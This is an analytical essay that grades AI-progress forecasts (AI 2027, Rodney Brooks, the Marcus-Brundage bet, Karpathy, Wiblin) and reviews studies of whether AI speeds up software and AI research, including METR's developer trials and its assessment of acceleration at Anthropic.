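- An outside shock interfered.
- The forecast was almost right.
- Only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one miss to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite one would have been worse.
- Something improbable just happened to happen.

Any of these can be true, but the experts relied on them much more after a miss than after a success, even though some of the successes must have been lucky too.

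According to *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts from both sides, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems, less than eleven months after the deadline. An optimist might naturally reply that only the timing was off. That concedes a lot in a dispute about pace, but it is still fair to compare the size of the errors. Someone who expected such a proof in 2025 was about a year out, while the Metaculus forecasters who expected this one in 2035 were about nine years out.

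The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives a sceptic's version of "almost right" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, where he reviews his old predictions. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he said would take much longer, but that depend on human help the companies don't disclose. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars kept sending staff requests for guidance at dark traffic lights. The staff couldn't answer fast enough, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cars evidently relied on the hidden help, so Brooks has a point.

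A defence like this is legitimate if the forecaster wrote down the relevant condition beforehand, or if outsiders can check the defence and the forecaster would accept it from an opponent. A legitimate defence explains the miss, but the forecast still counts as a miss in the forecaster's record.

### How the *AI 2027* forecasters graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 by how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on track, but some of those were easy to get right. For example, few people in April 2025 would have disputed the prediction that AI agents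 would impress people in chosen examples but be unreliable in practice.

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these a worse guide, even though these figures made their own forecast look better. There is a good argument for averaging over categories, since a category with many related predictions would otherwise dominate.

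The projected dates depend on which estimate of the pace is used. In the scenario, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months to reach that point, so the advance would start in December 2027. At 84% it would start in May 2027, and at 58% in April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028.

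The individual forecasts in AI 2027 had mixed results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

For METR's 80% time horizon, the grade depends on which forecast one checks. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, while the 0.66 figure is a fair test of the public forecast because readers saw that line.

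A wrong benchmark forecast isn't always a reason to change an AGI forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmarks mean little, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. It concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't update much after overshooting on the 2025 benchmarks.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

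#### The objection about research speed

Second Thoughts objected that the most important number, the one for uplift (how many times faster AI makes AI research), was only 17%. The 65% mostly reflected less important things, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% didn't mean uplift was growing at a sixth of the expected speed. He and Lifland had decided that uplift in early 2025 was already lower than they had thought when they wrote *AI 2027*, so the line started lower but had roughly the expected slope. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure was an educated guess. He also described progress as "17% slower", which is probably a slip, since he was explaining why the number was so low. The critic corrected the post in two places and regretted not having asked them first.

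A simple model that Lifland and colleagues published in August shows why the distinction matters. It concerns a related quantity, the uplift to coding, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 needed to automate coding, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. On those estimates, automating coding would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, putting the date at May 2028. If current uplift were 1.5, the date would be one doubling, or 5 months, later. If uplift were growing at 17% of the assumed rate, reaching 20 would take more than ten years instead of 21 months.

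Kokotajlo answers most of the objection in his reply, but he and Lifland did overestimate how much AI was already helping researchers when they wrote the scenario. By their own account, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally estimated it was in April.

### Medians that moved in both directions

The group's forecasts are easy to misread because they concern several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The bar is much higher for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

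*AI 2027* added to the confusion because it describes one course of events. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the group wrote down what seemed most likely on the main points but had to fill in details, such as the AIs' exact goals, that it considered only 10% or 20% likely. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several newspapers mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, and that the Washington Post made a faulty comparison with Kokotajlo's new median. The group admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

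These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Both men had moved their AGI dates later during 2025. In April 2026 they moved their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI earlier by about a year and a half. Swings like this don't by themselves show that anyone overreacted.

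In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the time it takes METR's horizon to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because of METR's revised series and newly tested models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that second change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was already in the trend data, but this isn't necessarily double counting, since a model's usefulness at a given horizon is also evidence of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

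It also helps to work out how strong each forecaster must have found the evidence. In January, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after late 2029. By August he gave that slightly more than 10%, so his odds had gone from even to roughly 1 to 7. He must have treated the evidence from those months as about seven times more probable if the Automated Coder was coming by late 2029 than if it wasn't. Lifland's median also moved two years, but his range is so wide that his credence in an arrival after early 2032 probably fell only from 50% to around 40%, which requires a ratio of about 1.5. They had different starting points, so neither need have reasoned badly. But someone who trusts them equally should ask Kokotajlo what happened between January and August to justify a ratio of 7.

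The August update introduced two alternatives to METR's time horizon for forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen each method's inputs.

The group also said that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or a company deliberately holds back, that condition won't have been met. The group could then legitimately use the first defence on Tetlock's list, because it stated the condition beforehand. It should also say how large a slowdown would count, because otherwise it could use this defence for any late arrival.

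### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He never changes the original wording, only the comments beside it. In January 2026, he judged that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic about how fast things would happen.

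One of his best predictions was that electric models wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. He recalls that some people were very offended by his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

His record on language models is less clear. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this, though he admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. But the original prediction was for something "beyond deep learning". Language models are deep learning, so a strict grader would call the prediction a miss so far.

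Many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in the 2030s. We can use such forecasts to show that an optimist was wrong, but not to measure how far off a sceptic was.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) marked seven predictions in mid-2026, before their dates had passed. Two concerned robots that help elderly people or carry parcels into houses. Brooks expects nobody to deploy either kind before 2028, because eight years have brought no visible progress. He is probably right, but an optimist would dispute his assumption that the next 18 months will resemble the last eight years, and he would have lost nothing by waiting.

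He also loosened his definition of a driverless taxi service. He had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote human help, which makes the prediction easier to prove wrong. He thinks it will hold anyway, because Waymo would have to expand from about 10 cities to 50 in a single year. The change also affects another prediction, that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. If Waymo's services count, that prediction has already failed, but he still lists it as open.

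Brooks responded better to an event outside his control. He had predicted frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to focus on the Moon. He explained this but still wrote that he had been too optimistic.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists the ten tasks in the bet. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

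Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are the hardest: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. So for Brundage to win, AI must be able to do at least two of those four. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide what was technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody had tried it.

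The bet is still open. After OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus said that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew, according to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The person who graded the 2025 predictions was slightly more generous and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is relevant to two of the tasks but completes neither. One requires a discovery with little or no human involvement, but Alpöge chose the approach. The other, the proof-checking task, requires converting 20 out of 20 existing papers from different areas of mathematics.

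#### What the odds reveal

Someone who risks L to win W breaks even if their chance of winning is L / (L + W). For Brundage that is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. If he was betting to come out ahead, he was at least that confident. Marcus breaks even with a 9% chance of winning, so his side of the bet shows only that he gave Brundage less than a 91% chance. He could have thought Brundage's chances were 80% or 1%. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

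The stakes are also smaller than they look. Both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage likes Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own, he loses very little by being wrong. His break-even point is still 91%, because his possible gain shrinks in the same proportion as his possible loss, but he has less reason to be careful.

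A bet's "implied probability" need not be anyone's credence. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus give an implied probability of 16.67% for a crash by the end of 2026, because Remmelt risks $5,000 on a crash and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) risks $25,000 against one. If both are betting to make money, Remmelt's credence in a crash is above 16.67% and Marcus's is below it.

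A bettor reveals more about their beliefs by offering odds on several dates. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a group of sceptics offered to bet that at most one milestone on a list would occur by a given date, at even odds for the start of 2026 or 3 to 1 in their own favour for the start of 2030. They needed to be 50% confident of winning to make the first offer but only 25% for the second, so they could have made both even if they expected quite fast progress by 2030.

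In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If he loses, the result will favour their forecast over one of 91% by about 9 to 1. It will be much weaker evidence about whether AI is improving fast. Suppose AI had a 30% chance of completing eight tasks if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. Success would favour fast progress by 15 to 1, but failure would favour slow progress by only 1.4 to 1.

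### Karpathy's two months

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents were "slop" and would need about a decade to work properly. He was comparing them with an employee or intern, and said they lacked abilities such as learning on the job. In December he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He added that programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves, and that it was as if someone had handed around a "powerful alien tool".

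In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin attributes the change to new coding agents that Karpathy had tried in between. Trying them gave Karpathy good evidence about programming, since he could compare their work with his own, and many other programmers using Claude Opus 4.5 were reporting the same thing.

Karpathy's December words show that he changed his mind about how useful agents already were to programmers, not that he "completely reversed his view", as the episode's introduction says. He gave no new date for AGI and didn't say that agents could now learn on the job, and Wiblin saw no progress on that problem. So Karpathy's October estimate of a decade may still stand, if he meant a decade until agents could replace an employee. But he had also cited the missing abilities as reasons why agents weren't much use yet, and that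 part of his argument failed within two months.

### Wiblin's bad timing

In January 2026, Wiblin explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* why forecasters had been moving their AGI dates later. In July he called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He was a little hard on himself, because 80,000 Hours had noted in the piece that many people thought Opus 4.5 was already changing things.

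He listed what had moved him towards an earlier AGI:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic was reporting that AI significantly sped up its work.
- Claude Mythos Preview had put the leading models about three months ahead of schedule.
- Running the models was cheaper than he had thought.

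Finally, Wiblin retracted an argument about cost. In January he had argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make them cost more than people. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then found that on METR's tasks the cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's. Wiblin noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but he stopped expecting costs to be a serious constraint over the next few years.

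He kept his view that AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s, partly because AI was still bad at messy work. For example, an AI managing a café in Stockholm had let the café's bank balance fall from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. METR's rising time horizons didn't change his view either, because they had risen about as fast as he expected.

Overall, he moved his AGI date about a year earlier. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, and by July he found it "imaginable". Nobody can score those phrases for accuracy, so it is hard to say whether he moved too far. He said he would change his view again if an AI-run shop competed successfully with human managers.

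One of his admissions was premature. In July he recalled that he had once predicted a renaissance in AI mathematics, and said it hadn't happened, "at least not yet". That autumn, AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems, so he would have been wrong to abandon the idea just because he had the date wrong.

### What makes a record informative

A record of forecasts is most useful when it gives dates and probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who chose five kinds of task, including playing games and doing mathematics. For each kind, the forecaster named something AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and something harder with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The forecaster underestimated AI if it manages all ten, and overestimated it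 if it manages only two. Brooks's newest predictions, for the decade to 2036, have no probabilities. One is that companies will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", which optimists and sceptics could probably both claim to have expected.

The list of predictions also has to be complete. Someone who makes twenty predictions by tossing a coin will get about ten right, and can seem skilled by mentioning only those. Brooks deserves credit for keeping his misses public and for admitting that he nearly predicted Bitcoin would collapse to $200. He sensibly left that prediction out because he knew nothing about the subject. But readers can't count the predictions that other people considered and never published, so a forecaster should ideally choose the questions before knowing which ones look easy.

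Finally, the answers to the questions must have been in doubt. Marcus correctly predicted in 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. If a sceptic would have given that a 99% chance and an optimist 90%, his success favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. If they had instead given 70% and 30%, either outcome would have favoured one of them by 2.3 to 1. Matching that evidence would take about nine successes like Marcus's, even if all nine were independent.

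## Studies of whether AI speeds up software and AI research

Forecasts of very fast progress usually assume that AI already speeds up the people who build it, or soon will. The most reliable way to check is to let people use AI on only some tasks, chosen at random. METR ran a trial like this with programmers in early 2025 and published the result that July.

### The trial that found a slowdown

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and collected 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

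Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the slowdown can't simply mean that developers used AI on the hardest ones. But 16 people are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. People who have worked on a project for years also have less to gain from a tool with no prior exposure to it. So the trial is good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected these developers' speed, but weak evidence about other programmers, and no evidence about how fast the tools were improving.

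Some sceptics treat the 19% slowdown as a lasting fact about AI. When METR published an update in February 2026, Moon (2026) claimed that the headline finding "hasn't changed", although METR had written that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. Some optimists misread the same update as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive, an error Bowley corrected in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

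The trial does show that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, which matters for later studies. In *wunan's shortform*, a reader used the trial to reject a report from Anthropic in which heavy users of AI put their own speed-up at a median of 2 times. If people think a task took 20% less time when it took 19% more, they overestimate their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.8). Dividing by 1.5 reduces the heavy users' 2 to 1.3 and the 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls to 8, so the error found in the trial can't by itself account for such a large number. But nobody knows whether the same factor applies to larger claims.

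### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI making no difference.

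The change between the two trials, from 19% longer to 18% shorter, is harder to attribute to chance. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent puts it at a little over two standard errors. But only some of the original developers returned, and AI may already have helped them more, or less, than the others in the first trial.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data were unreliable. A growing number of developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long they had spent on each task.

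The refusals can greatly lower a study's estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers and does nothing for another five, so the average saving is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to work without AI, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured average saving falls to about 8%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But the refusals show only that developers value the tools, and the developers in the first trial also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR said that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

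### Lines of code and staff surveys

Without a usable trial, researchers have used company records. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of the new code was worth as much as a line of the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

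A simplified model shows how eight times the code might amount to only twice the research. Suppose that output depends on code and on other work, such as choosing experiments, and that code has a weight of one third:

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output has grown by a factor of about 1.6.

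In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence either way on whether AI is accelerating research, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Optimists who cite staff surveys as evidence of acceleration should hold them to the same standard.

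### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR needed Anthropic's internal data to get better evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

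METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, bases its main measurement on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

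The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam's related explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading companies. A company that is catching up can speed up a great deal even if the most advanced models aren't improving any faster.

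METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so on METR's figures AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the true acceleration is 1.3 times, and 2.6 times if it is 3 times.

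### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's only protection was that it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the report's findings depended on that material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Readers can check the scores of models that Anthropic has released, but they have to trust METR about the unreleased ones, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training these between July and October. Readers also have to accept that 80% is a sensible guess without seeing most of what it is based on, and trust that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.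 METR isn't confident that there is no such bottleneck, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

They also need to trust Anthropic, because METR relied on its data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

Seeing the full report wouldn't necessarily end the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the doubling was the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

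Anthropic's behaviour in August is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted a dramatic number before it sold shares to the public. In a public report that month, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

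The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So Anthropic had reason to report a low number in August and perhaps to like a high one in November.

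Anthropic may make some of this easier to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a 5 November statement in which McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks". Figures on how Anthropic's headcount, experiments and spending on AI agents grew over the same period would be much more useful than another headline multiplier, because outsiders could use them to test other explanations.

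### Other explanations for the doubling

A single large jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models usually improve by 15 points a year, but one year they gain an extra 10 points from a one-off step, such as moving to a much larger model. They gain 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next year.

Claude Mythos may have been such a step. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump plus an acceleration of less than 1.9 times. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times as fast. dprkay adds that with so few models and such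 wide error bars, the pattern might even be noise that happens to match what people expected.

Hiring is another possible explanation. As dprkay points out, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. A third researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains open how much came from AI. This finding and METR's 80% could both be right, though they seem to conflict. METR ruled out only faster growth in training computing power, but companies also spend money on researchers, experiments and data, and increasing amounts on running AI agents. An economist could count spending on agents as an input, while METR would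 count the resulting progress as due to AI.

Separating the two requires knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had spent the same money without agents. A company could test this on a small scale by randomly assigning some research teams a large budget for agents and the others the same amount for staff and experiments. METR's experience with developers suggests that many researchers would refuse to join the second group.

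The way companies train their models may also produce a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's figures from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for this, and the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the share could no longer rise so fast. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress there hadn't slowed by October 2026. A clear slowdown in 2027 would favour this explanation over one in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

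### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They stressed that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. If staff and computing power had equal weights in a formula like the one above, employees would have to become 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress by 1.7 times.

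They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
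| What staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods behind these dates use figures from Anthropic, and none replaces METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, so the dates aren't independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on METR being right. They also tried to work out why their earlier model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They considered changes to the model's settings and structure but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

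They ran their model again on the assumption that the AI-driven speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May 2026. This pushed the date later, but the assumption implies very fast growth, because the increase over the historical pace would have gone from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, 3.5 times as much in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, Anthropic would be making progress at about three and a half times its historical pace by May 2027. If METR or someone else then found a pace close to 1.7 times the historical one, that would be strong evidence against this group's new forecasts. And if METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right, the AI-driven speed-up was still only about 1.2 in November, so there would be no growth since May to extrapolate.

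Zvi changed his forecasts only a little, and he argues that people who needed a large change had made an earlier mistake. His best evidence is that Anthropic's technical card for its model Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. People who had read the card and still found METR's figure of 1.9 astonishing had probably given the card too little weight. But Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts in August, before the card came out.

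METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. They reasoned that research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so a large speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. That expectation was sensible, but it was wrong if the new measurement is right. Zvi's argument is fairest to people who ignored the public evidence, and least fair to people who had considered it and had an explicit reason to expect less.

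### OpenAI's smaller effect

OpenAI's November figures may not contradict METR's, even though they show the company's best models gaining 16.4 index points a year, only about a sixth more than Epoch's 14. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, whereas this comparison sets one company's models, starting in August 2025, against the best models from any company, starting in late 2024. A gain of 16.4 points a year would be a 1.6-fold acceleration if OpenAI's models had been gaining 10 a year before August 2025, but almost no acceleration if they had been gaining 16. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its index for earlier years.

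dprkay estimates Anthropic's recent growth on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as OpenAI's, Anthropic's unreleased models should be improving faster than OpenAI's by more than 12 points a year. Epoch can test this once Anthropic releases them. If they are no further ahead than usual, either the scales differ or Anthropic's index overstates the gain.

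Within OpenAI, the use of AI has grown far faster than the results. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

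Ideas may be one of them. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some people who worked on the early stages of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely.

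OpenAI also found a better way to ask its staff how much AI helps. It asked 101 employees what they would give up for three months to keep the most advanced coding agents, rather than asking them for a multiplier. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Someone who would rather have 60 colleagues with agents than 100 without them must think that agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive (100 divided by 60). If staff and computing power count equally toward progress, this would make progress as a whole about 1.3 times as fast.

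That is much closer to OpenAI's index than to the multipliers in Anthropic's Slack polls. The answers were hypothetical, since nobody actually had to give up a colleague. But the question is harder to answer carelessly than "How many times faster are you?", and METR could ask Anthropic's staff the same question.

### Minutes or hours

Naam's figures for real work look even less like an acceleration, since he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecast. He puts the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while extrapolation from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

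His choice of 80% matters a lot. OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours are enough for a rough fit of the curve that METR uses:

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The fit uses only two points for each month, and the 80% horizons lie well outside their range, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the fit suggests how an optimist and a sceptic could both be right about the same data, because the agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon in real work doubled nearly as fast as horizons on METR's benchmark do, though from a much lower level.

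The gap between benchmarks and real work is also smaller at 50% success than at 80%, a factor of about 16 rather than 33. This is because, on these numbers, success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks. One would expect this if many failures have little to do with length, such as those caused by vague instructions or an unfamiliar kind of code.

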